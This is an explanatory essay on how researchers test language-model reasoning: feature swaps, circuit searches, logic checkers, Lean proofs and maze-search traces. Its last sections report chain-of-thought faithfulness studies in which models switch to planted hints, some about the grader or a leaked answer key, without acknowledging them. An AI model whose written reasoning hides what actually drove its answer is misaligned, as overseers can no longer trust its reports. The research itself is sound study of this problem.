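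The results cover only pairs of prompts where the model answered both correctly. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B solved 87.0% of the clean prompts and Llama-3.1-8B solved 63.9%. Qwen solved both prompts in 75.4% of the pairs, and Llama did so in 38.4%. A model that always answered "True" would never qualify, because the two prompts in a pair have opposite answers. But a model that guessed at random would get both right a quarter of the time, so Llama's sample may include a fair number of lucky guesses.

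The excluded failures include problems about contradictions, such as "A and ¬A", which need no facts because the expression is always false. Qwen3-14B got only 54.1% of these right. On problems about expressions that are always true, such as "A or ¬A", its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 51.4% when the expression came first, and the staged picture doesn't explain why.

Surprisingly, the truth values in the facts sometimes still mattered in late layers, after the model had passed most of the information on. This happened more with rules that were difficult for a model, with a moderate average correlation of 0.449. Perhaps the models use the premises again when they have not condensed them into an intermediate result.

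The researchers also sorted attention heads into three roles. Splitting heads mark the boundaries between clauses, transmission heads collect information at the end of a clause, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the truth values. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads lowered D by 0.74, while ablating 64 random heads raised it by 0.04. Some gap was likely, because the researchers had given roles only to heads whose ablation did damage, and they drew the random heads from the rest. The test confirms on new prompts that the selected heads matter, but not that the role names are right.

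The roles are also less clear outside the Qwen models. In Llama, ablating only eight heads cut accuracy to about 55%, whichever role the heads had. In Mistral, ablating random heads did severe damage too. The researchers also describe a middle-layer step that moves truth values from the facts to the letters in the expression. They call this step universal, but report that it was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral.

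### Swapping Texas for California

The best-known intervention on a chain of inference comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. They gave the model a two-hop question, asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model might reach the answer, Austin, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it might simply have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

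*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how researchers studied a language model using a replacement model, a second network trained to imitate the first but built so that its components are visible. They used it because individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The replacement model's components, called features, often correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas.

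The researchers used the replacement model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to other features and to the answer. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, raw graphs are complicated, so the researchers often group related features by hand, such as several about Texas. For the Dallas question, the graph showed that the Texas feature became active before the model produced "Austin".

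The route through Texas was still only a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature in the original model and inserted one related to California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is stronger evidence than an ablation would be. If suppressing the Texas feature made the model lose the answer, that would show only that the feature mattered somehow, since a model can lose an answer for many reasons. The swap changed the answer to "Sacramento", as the hypothesis had predicted. That is the right answer for California, so the later computation must have responded to *which* state was represented. If the feature had affected the answer only by being large, as in the network version of Davidson's climber, there would be no reason to expect California's capital.

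The swap doesn't show that the Texas feature was the only route to "Austin". A direct association between Dallas and Austin could also have contributed, and the California feature could have outweighed it. To find out, an experimenter would have to suppress the Texas feature without replacing it and measure how much support for "Austin" remained.

The example is also not quite deduction from stated premises, because the model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. But the conclusion follows from those two facts, and the intermediate result, Texas, has the same role as B in a chain from A to C.

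The researchers had to train the replacement model, and each graph took a great deal of human work and covered only one prompt. Šekrst and Geld consider this kind of test valid but think it doesn't scale. They point out that a commercial model has millions of features and that people use it billions of times a day.

They also raise a problem about the replacement model. Researchers accept it because its outputs match those of the original, but two mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test and still work differently. The graph therefore strictly explains only the replacement. They answer that the intervention provides a partly independent check, because the original model produced "Sacramento", and the replacement's predictions would tend to fail in that test if it had misrepresented the computation. Some doubt remains, because the features the researchers manipulated belong to the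 replacement.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

An explanation that passes a causal test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

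The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and keeping the versions that still gave every answer correctly. They found 85 circuits, each with an average of 535.8 interpretations, where an interpretation is a consistent way of assigning a logical operation to each neuron. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and the researchers found 159 such places in total.

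When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

Some of these rivals are less troubling than they seem from the numbers alone. A circuit that works after the rest of the network is removed shows what those neurons can do alone, which may differ from what they do in the complete network. The researchers tested the 159 locations inside the complete network, so that objection doesn't apply to them. However, exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are few situations in which two algorithms could behave differently. The chain problems in the running example have billions of possible inputs. A wider range of tests should rule out more rivals, though nobody has shown that it would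 leave just one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several other replies. A pragmatic one is that if an explanation lets people predict and control the network, it may not matter whether other explanations do too. Another is to prefer the simplest circuit, but they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation, and simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. A third is to require more of an explanation, for instance that it account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They accept that large language models might not have this problem, but think that anyone who believes so has to show why.

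Hong and colleagues' tests show that their 13 heads transmit the effect of the question and that each of the four kinds of head is needed within the group. The tests don't rule out that another group of heads would also pass, or that a description other than "locate, move, process, decide" would also fit.

### Maps that do the work themselves

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, a researcher has to specify which activations correspond to the algorithm's intermediate results. A single result is often spread over many neurons, so the researcher trains a function called an alignment map to find it. The researcher then takes the intermediate result from one input, inserts it while the network processes another input, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

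Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if the map can be as complicated as one likes. Under five assumptions, *any* algorithm that solves a task fits *any* network that solves it:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
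4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since the activations still contain the whole input, the reasoning can take place in the map, which can calculate the algorithm's intermediate result from them whether or not the network ever does. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the required output.

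In one experiment, the task was to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The researchers used Pythia language models that couldn't do the task because their weights were still random. With a flexible enough map, the match with a proposed algorithm was 100%, even on sentences not used to train the map.

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, and most researchers use linear ones, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. With linear maps, the largest Pythia model in the experiment came close to a perfect match only after training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. But there is good evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity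 to allow. Flexible maps can also fall short in practice. In another task, the match with one of the three algorithms never rose much above 50%, which the researchers attribute to a map that was too small.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the three studies of deduction, because they copied or averaged activations directly, without training a map. It applies in part to the Dallas case. The features there came from a trained network, but that network was trained to imitate the model rather than to find a state that behaves like "Texas". This makes it much harder to fit the features to the hypothesis, although grouping them by hand makes it somewhat easier again.

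### Breaking parts of a known machine

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested their field's methods on a simulated 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers already understood completely. The simulated chip ran three video games, and they could record the state of every transistor at every moment and remove any transistor.

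Removing some transistors stopped just one of the games. Those transistors weren't specific to that game, though a careless researcher might have announced the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor". Transistors carry out small general operations, and a game fails when it requires one that is missing. Jonas and Kording had far better data than anyone has about a brain, but their analyses still didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

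An ablation that shows only that a head is necessary for syllogisms has the same weakness. The head that lowers B's score in GPT-2 may do something more general, such as discouraging repetition, and help with syllogisms only because they repeat a term.

The Dallas experiment is more informative because it changes specific content and predicts a specific result. The equivalent for the chip would be to find where it stores a player's three remaining lives, change the number to five, and see five lives on the screen. That would establish what the location stores, but explaining the whole chip would take much more than one such finding.

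### Calling a state "Texas"

A feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't come with a name, so somebody has to label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and deciding what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld warn that a label can predict very well when a feature will be active and still describe only something that tends to accompany what the feature really does. Such a label may fail on different data.

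In the Dallas question, the feature labeled "Texas" might instead represent "the state whose capital is Austin", or a loose cluster of things associated with Texas. The result of the swap to California is consistent with all three interpretations. A researcher could distinguish them by asking other questions that require identifying the state, such as which states border the one that contains Dallas. If swapping in the California feature then produces "Oregon, Nevada and Arizona", the state's name is a better label than one about its capital.

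Naming a feature involves verbal interpretation, but the words are the researcher's, and an experiment can prove them wrong. A model's verbal account of itself, by contrast, might be accepted because it sounds right.

The label is also necessary. Without it, the finding would be that replacing one pattern of numbers with another changed the output from one token to another. To recognize "Sacramento" as the *right* result of the swap, a researcher has to know that the patterns stand for states and that Sacramento is the capital of California. For deduction, the researcher needs to know the logic. Suppose a researcher replaces the pattern for "the chain from A has reached C" with the one for "the chain from A has reached K" in the running example. The researcher can predict from the rules that the network will now answer "no", because none of the five rules leads on from K. Running the network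 with the changed activations tests that prediction.

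## Checking written reasoning with formal logic

In the experiments on Texas and California, researchers described the network's activations in their own words. Logical checking instead starts from words that the system writes itself. Psychologists first worked out how to treat such words as data when studying people, before language models existed.

### Thinking aloud as evidence

In 1961, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared a program called the General Problem Solver with a student working on the same logic problem. The task was to turn R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R using twelve permitted rules, where ∨ means "or". The student said aloud whatever came to mind. The program looked for a difference between the current expression and the target, then searched for a rule that would reduce it. Newell and Simon set the transcript of the student's speech, called a protocol, beside a printout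 of the program's steps. They treated the program as a theory of the student's thinking and tested it by how well its steps matched the transcript.

This only works if the speech reflects the thinking. K. Anders Ericsson and Simon set out the conditions in *Protocol Analysis* (1984). People can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Saying it aloud may slow them down but mostly doesn't change the order of their thoughts. A report made immediately after a short task is also fairly good. But asking people to explain or justify what they are doing makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they solve the problem. Steps that have become automatic don't reach attention, so even a good protocol has gaps.

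These conditions depend on a theory of human memory, and there is no agreed equivalent for language models. Like thinking aloud, a chain of thought comes before the answer. But people can usually think the same thoughts in silence, while a model may need the text to store its intermediate results. Models have also learned from a vast amount of human explanation, so a model could write something that reads like a think-aloud protocol without going through the process a person would.

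### Checking a flawed argument

In the broken chain from earlier, the rules are E→F, C→K, B→C, A→B and D→E, and the question is whether A→F follows. A model might write: "Suppose A is true. Then B is true, so C is true. That makes D true, which gives us E and then F. So A→F." A checker splits this text into steps, translates each step into a formula, and tests whether it follows from the rules and the earlier steps.

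| Written step | Formula | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose A is true | A | Assumption, so nothing to test |
| Then B is true | B | Yes, by A→B |
| So C is true | C | Yes, by B→C |
| That makes D true | D | No |
| Which gives us E | E | Yes, if D is allowed to stand |
| And then F | F | Yes, if E is allowed to stand |
| So A→F | A→F | Only if all the steps above are allowed to stand |

To test the fourth step, the checker adds its negation to everything accepted so far:

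$$E\to F,\quad C\to K,\quad B\to C,\quad A\to B,\quad D\to E,\quad A,\quad B,\quad C,\quad \neg D$$

A program called a solver then looks for a way to make all of these true together. If there were none, D would follow. But the solver returns the same counterexample as before (A, B, C and K true, the rest false), which shows that D does not follow and how the step fails.

The number of errors depends on whether the checker keeps D when it checks the later steps. If it does, it finds one bad step. If it discards D, the next two steps and the conclusion fail as well.

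The fourth step is invalid, but one could also say that it lacks a premise, because adding C→D would make it valid. A solver can't determine which description is right, because any step becomes valid if one adds a premise saying that the conclusion is true if the earlier steps are. Somebody has to judge whether the writer was entitled to the extra premise. In this puzzle the writer clearly wasn't, because the problem lists all its rules. In an argument about tax or medicine, a writer may reasonably leave C→D unsaid.

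A third kind of fault is a step that is valid but irrelevant to the goal. If the model had written "C is true, so K is true", the step would follow from C→K, but no rule leads on from K. To detect this, the checker has to compare the text with a proof that reaches the goal.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, were among the first to check language models' written steps in this way on a large scale. Their test, PrOntoQA, generates problems such as this: each cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, and Fae is a cat. True or false: Fae is not herbivorous. Every step in the expected proof is an instance of modus ponens:

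$$\forall x\,(\text{cat}(x)\to\text{carnivore}(x)),\quad \text{cat}(\text{fae})\quad\vdash\quad \text{carnivore}(\text{fae})$$

The first formula means that every cat is a carnivore, and the symbol ⊢ means that what comes after it can be proved from what comes before.

A simple grammar produces the sentences, so a conventional parser can turn the model's steps back into formulas without a language model. Any sentence the parser can't parse counts as an error. Many problems use invented words such as "wumpus", because a model trained on text that says cats are carnivores might answer a question about cats without using the premises.

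Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, both now very old models, in 48 experiments of 400 problems each. They sorted each step of the models' reasoning by whether it was valid, whether it took one inference or skipped some, and whether it helped. Only the largest version of InstructGPT did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented words, about 93% of its steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid.

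Most of the model's failed proofs nevertheless first went wrong at a step that was valid but didn't help the proof. For example, the model would conclude from "Fae is a carnivore" that Fae is a mammal, which is true but not needed. It sometimes returned to the correct proof, though this became less likely the longer it had strayed. Saparov and He conclude that the model could make individual deductions but had trouble planning a proof.

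This finding shows how the model fails, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed. The text shows that the model took the wrong branch, but explaining why would require a description more like the one Brinkmann and colleagues gave for their tree network.

When the premises were true in the real world, the model did much better, and its performance didn't drop between three-step and five-step problems. It probably used knowledge from training to skip steps. So even when a proof from true premises is valid, the answer may have come partly from that knowledge.

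### From 2023 to 2025

In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested leading models from three dates on PrOntoQA. They used 300 problems of one to three steps, with premises that are false in the real world and distracting sentences added. The table shows selected results for prompts that didn't ask for reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers that included every required step | Average tokens written |
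|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original release (2023) | 48% | 0% | 3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 1% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3% | 59.7% | 88 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 90.6% | 300 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 94.3% | 99% | 1,812 |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 99.3% | 891 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 100% | 214 |

GPT-4 usually wrote just "True" or "False" and was right 83% of the time. Those answers include no written steps for a logician to check, so any explanation of them has to come from somewhere else.

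The later models wrote out their reasoning without being told to. In an earlier paper on the 2023 and 2024 models, *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), McGinness and Baumgartner concluded that reasoning ability had stopped improving and that most of the apparent gains came from this habit. The 2025 models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, overturned that conclusion. Their scores on PrOntoQA problems of this size are so close to perfect that the problems can hardly distinguish them from newer models.

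A response counts in the column for required steps if all the facts and rules in the expected proof appear somewhere in it, so a response that also contains an invalid step could still count. To identify the steps, McGinness and Baumgartner read 835 responses by hand and wrote 118 search patterns to catch the different ways models phrased the same rule.

McGinness and Baumgartner also asked models to reason in a particular order, such as backwards from the question. Under this instruction, 98.7% of GPT-4's answers were correct, and 96% of those included every step, but only 45.7% had the steps in the requested order. By 2025, DeepSeek R1 followed the order in 96.7% of its correct answers. They call following the requested order "faithfulness", but their experiment doesn't test whether the text describes what produced the answer.

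### Strategies in the text

Two valid proofs of the same conclusion can use different methods. The proof of A→E at the start begins with the assumption that A is true and derives what else must be true. Maltoni and Ferrara's network instead produced a series of conditionals, A→B, B→C and so on. Psychologists call the first method supposition following and the second chain construction.

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, looked for such strategies in five open models. They took 12 problems about coloured marbles that Van der Henst and colleagues had given to people in a 2002 study, told the models they were in an experiment, and asked them to "think aloud". Each model answered every problem five times. Two annotators labelled all 300 responses by hand for strategy and soundness, and agreed almost perfectly.

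The models used several strategies that people use. Llama 2 models mostly followed suppositions or built chains, while Mistral-7B combined premises into new compound statements as often as it followed suppositions. No model drew the diagrams that people used most often, perhaps because the people had pencil and paper. Some models translated the problem into symbols, which none of the people had done.

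The models gave right answers far more often than they reasoned soundly. Llama-2-70B, the best of the five, got 56.7% of the answers right but reasoned soundly in only 31.7% of its responses. Llama-2-7B got 46.7% right and never reasoned soundly. Half of the conclusions followed from their premises, so a model could get about half the answers right by guessing. In a few cases, the reasoning was sound but the final answer was wrong.

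Models repeatedly made certain errors. They inferred A→C from A→¬B and B→C, dropping the "not". They also inferred ¬A→¬B from A→B, a mistake people make too. Classifying errors this way is more informative than counting wrong answers, because it can help predict which problems a model will get wrong.

These are small models from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting problem is that a strategy label may not describe how the model reached its answer. Mondorf and Plank acknowledge that their analysis is behavioural and doesn't cover internal mechanisms. The tree network traced its path from the leaf up but wrote it from the root down, so an annotator who read only its output would have named the wrong strategy. Ericsson and Simon gave reasons to expect that people speak their thoughts in the order they have them. Without similar reasons for models, it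 is safest to treat "supposition following" as a description of the text.

### Checking ordinary prose

PrOntoQA's sentences are easy to parse because a program wrote them. For ordinary prose, recent checkers use a language model as the translator. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe one that also looks for unstated premises. It handles each step of a chain of thought as follows:

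1. A language model translates the step into a formula, adding new terms to the vocabulary if it needs them. If repeated attempts fail, the step is *untranslatable*.
2. A solver tests whether the formula conflicts with what the checker has accepted so far. If so, it is a *contradiction*.
3. The solver tests whether the formula already follows. If so, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, the language model proposes extra premises from the source text or from common sense. The solver discards any that conflict with what is already there, since contradictory premises would entail everything. If the remaining ones don't support the step, it is *ungrounded*.

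In their example, a benefits rule covers children under 21 who live with a parent, and Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The chain of thought includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". This doesn't follow from his year of birth until somebody says how ages work, so the checker adds a premise:

$$\forall x,y.\;\text{age}(x,y)\le y-\text{birthYear}(x)$$

In words, a person's age in any year is at most that year minus the year of birth. For Charlie, the limit is 2023 − 2005 = 18, so the step passes the check.

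Feng and colleagues tested the checker on ProofWriter logic puzzles, tax law questions and biomedical questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table's last column isn't in their paper but is calculated from their figures.

| Problems | Chains of thought that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
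| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |
| Biomedical | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |

They describe a pass as a strong predictor of a right answer, which seems fair for the logic puzzles. But on the biomedical questions, chains of thought that passed led to right answers only about four percentage points more often than those that failed. In every set except the puzzles, most right answers came with reasoning that the checker rejected, usually because a step was ungrounded.

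The extra premises account for nearly all the passes. Without them, only 3.3% of the chains passed on the logic puzzles, 2.9% on the biomedical questions and 0.6% on tax law. Making the hidden premises visible also lets a reader decide whether to accept them. Another language model rated most of the premises acceptable, but rated roughly a fifth of the common-sense ones unnecessary.

Feng and colleagues then showed the model its errors and let it rewrite its reasoning. On the logic puzzles, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two sets, the pass rate rose by 8 to 10 points and accuracy by about one point or less. A model that has already answered and then revises its reasoning until it passes is producing something close to an after-the-fact explanation, so the validity of the revised reasoning is little evidence of where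 the first answer came from.

### How translation goes wrong

A solver checks only the formulas. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can prove the formalized reasoning follows from the premises but can't guarantee that the sentences or the premises are correct.

Their example about Charlie shows how easily a formula can miss part of a sentence's meaning. They write that if the model had generated "Charlie is at most 15", the checker would have reported a contradiction with the premise about ages. But that premise sets only an upper limit. "At most 18" and "at most 15" are both true of a ten-year-old, so the solver would find no contradiction. People know that someone born in 2005 must be at least 17 in 2023, but the formula leaves this out. The checker should still find no support for the claim, so it might well catch the mistake, but it would report an unsupported claim instead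 of the contradiction its designers expected.

A worse error is to repair a flawed argument unnoticed. In the broken chain, the step from C to D has no support. A checker that looks for missing premises could propose C→D, and the solver would accept it because it is consistent with all five rules, so the flawed argument would pass. The only protection is a second judgement that C→D isn't in the problem, and in this design a language model makes that judgement too. A translator can also repair an argument earlier, by writing the formula the author should have meant instead of the one the sentence expresses.

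Sadeddine and Suchanek argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment* that if we don't trust a language model to reason, we have no reason to trust its translation into logic. Their system, VANESSA, parses sentences with fixed grammatical rules instead. They originally built it to check chains of thought, but in this paper they use it to answer questions directly.

Without a language model, VANESSA is rarely wrong but often gives no verdict. On FOLIO, a set of problems with varied, natural wording, every "yes" or "no" it gave was correct, but it found only 3% of the answers it should have found, because it treats differently worded sentences as unrelated. For example, if anyone who likes bread has a certain property and Lisa is a fan of bread, it can't conclude that Lisa has the property. A second version uses a language model only to judge whether one short sentence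 implies another, such as whether "Lisa is a fan of bread" implies "Lisa likes bread". On FOLIO, this version found 41% of the answers it should have found, but only 59% of its "yes" and "no" verdicts were correct.

These results come from a model with 8 billion weights, and a stronger one would presumably judge the short sentences better. The compromise is still attractive because a person can check such a judgement at a glance, without the training needed to check a page of formulas.

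Translating problems into formal logic is much easier when their wording is uniform, as it is in PrOntoQA. McGinness and Baumgartner had three small models, with 10 to 14 billion weights, translate PrOntoQA problems for a solver called Z3, which did all the deduction. With three worked translations in the prompt, accuracy was at least 99.3%, and the method took far less computing than running DeepSeek R1.

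A logic solver can catch some bad translations by testing the question and its negation separately against the premises. Exactly one of them should be consistent with the premises. If both are, the translation has lost some information, and if neither is, its premises contradict each other. In either case, the model can then revise the translation. But a translation that only drops a "not" from the question would pass this test and give the opposite answer.

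### Proofs written in Lean

A model can avoid some of these problems by writing its proof in a formal language from the start. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code that a small, well-tested program checks. The running example might look like this:

```
theorem chain (A B C D E : Prop)
    (ab : A → B) (bc : B → C) (cd : C → D) (de : D → E) : A → E :=
  fun a => de (cd (bc (ab a)))
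```

The first two lines list the statements, name the four rules and give the theorem, A→E. The last line is the proof. It applies the rule `ab` to `a`, a proof of A, to get a proof of B, and continues in the same way up to E. If the model left out `cd` and wrote `de (bc (ab a))`, Lean would reject the proof, because `de` requires a proof of D and `bc (ab a)` is a proof of C.

Nobody has to translate the steps, so the checker can't repair them unnoticed, but somebody still has to translate the problem. If a model formalized the broken chain and listed C→D among its rules, Lean would accept the proof of A→F as valid, but it would be a proof for a different problem. People translated three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced Lean proofs for them.

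Lean is also better suited to mathematics than to other subjects because it has a large library of established definitions and theorems that a proof can cite. As Feng and colleagues point out, methods that tie every statement to that library are limited to mathematics, and there's no comparable library for tax law or common knowledge about birthdays.

### Right answers after invalid traces

Even a perfect check of the text can't show whether the text had anything to do with the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained language models with half a billion weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, each model wrote out a search in a rigid format that a program could check without translation.

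The training examples came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where *g* is the number of moves from the start to cell *n* and *h* is an estimate of the number still to go. In these mazes, *h* is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. Each line of the written search, or trace, records one action. For instance, `create 3 3 c1 c2` adds the cell at column 3, row 3 to the list, with one move made and an estimated two to go. A later line beginning with `close` records that the algorithm has explored the cell. A program can therefore check whether each cell is free, whether the numbers are right, and whether the algorithm would have taken that cell next.

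Models trained on written search traces did better at solving mazes than models trained on solutions alone, but they often produced an invalid trace and then a correct path. If a model solved mazes by carrying out the written search, its correct answers should follow valid traces.

The researchers then trained other models on swapped traces. Each example paired a maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze, so the trace did not show how to solve the problem. These models performed about as well as those trained on the correct traces, and often better on kinds of maze they had not seen in training.

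Further training with reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths but did not reliably make the traces more valid, and sometimes made them less valid. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as a record of thinking, describes this as unsurprising because this kind of training usually rewards only the final answer. Trace length also had little to do with how hard the maze was, although a longer search should produce a longer trace.

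*Position* suggests that an irrelevant trace may help because models can benefit from any consistent pattern in the training data, whatever it means. Another possibility is that the trace helps in the same way as filler tokens. Both explanations could be true, and the swapping experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

The experiment shows that a trace doesn't have to be a valid search for the model to benefit. It is weaker evidence about models that learned from correct traces, because those models may use their traces even if other models don't need them. An invalid trace may also be mostly right. If one wrong number is enough to fail a trace of several hundred lines, the rest could still have guided the model to the path. To find out whether a model uses its trace, researchers would have to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

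These models also differ greatly from one trained on much of the internet. The content of swapped traces never helps a small network trained on them, so its training doesn't reward using that content. A large model has learned from text in which earlier sentences usually do bear on later ones. Still, the result shows that we can't infer that a model uses its written steps just from its doing better when it writes them.

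Developers could try to reward a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) moves toward this for deduction by putting A\* searches for proofs into ordinary sentences and deriving training rewards from them. Such training could make the text a better record of some search, but researchers would still need to test separately whether the network's answer depends on that search.

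### A valid proof and the answer beside it

A valid proof still justifies its conclusion no matter what produced it. If a checker accepts the four-step proof of A→E, then A→E follows from the rules, even if the proof came from the arrow-spotting network or from random typing. Someone who wants to know whether to believe the conclusion needs only correct premises, a correct translation and a reliable checker.

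The reply is correct, but it shows only that A→E follows, without explaining why the network output "yes". A checked proof confirms a single answer, and because the network may be relying on a shortcut, each new answer needs its own proof and check.

The gap between the two questions also counts against Perrier's idea that a checked proof certifies faithfulness. Maltoni and Ferrara's half-trained network produced correct steps but near-random verdicts, so it would have received the certificate whenever its verdict happened to be right. The gap doesn't affect the more modest claim by Li and colleagues that logic can validate a model's outputs.

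The objection is weaker when the proof itself is the output to be explained. If a model writes a long Lean proof of a new theorem, there is no separate "yes" that it might have reached by a shortcut. A model doesn't produce such a proof by luck, so something in the system must be sensitive to which statements follow from others. The proof doesn't show how the model found it or how many dead ends came first, but its validity is strong evidence about the system's abilities.

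In one of the systems above, the logical account does explain the answer. When a small model translates a PrOntoQA problem and Z3 solves it, the solver's deduction produces "true" or "false". Changing a premise in the formulas changes the result for logical reasons, and the method works with any names and any order of premises. The translation, which happens inside a neural network, remains unexplained.

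## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model can write a valid proof that plays no part in producing its answer. Researchers can test for this without access to the model's internals. They can either add a hint to the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it, or edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model correctly answers "no" to the broken chain, where A→F doesn't follow. An experimenter asks again, adding "A professor thinks the answer is yes", and the model now answers "yes". The remark probably made the difference, so the experimenter reads the new chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor. Over many questions, this gives a rate:

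$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the text acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

The test excludes questions where adding the hint doesn't change the answer, because the hint may have had no influence to report. The result measures whether the text leaves out one known influence. Many papers call this a faithfulness rate, although it is closer to a measure of completeness.

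Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for the new question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the pattern never appeared in the chains of thought. The chains of thought contained other reasons for whichever answer the model had picked.

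In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

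### Twelve newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the same six categories of hint. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion weights, and several came out in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

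| What the hint claimed | Switches to the hinted answer | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question's metadata list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

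The table leaves out the remaining hint, which moved the target option to the top of the list and caused only 186 switches.

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest, 89.9%. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion weights had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Yanda Chen and colleagues reported for it. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that the studies judged acknowledgement by different standards. So neither number should count as a fixed property of the model.

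The measured rate of acknowledgement can depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. Young also used a less strict method, which counted a text as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain key phrases and sent the remaining texts to a panel of three other models. By that method, the rate was 97.3%. So in roughly four out of ten switches, the text seems to have mentioned the professor but based the answer on something else. Such a text is misleading as well as incomplete, because it suggests that the remark made no difference when the model would probably have answered differently without it.

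Young also compared the chain of thought with the reply that follows it. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of what came before it. Either way, someone who reads only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

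### Hints in logic puzzles

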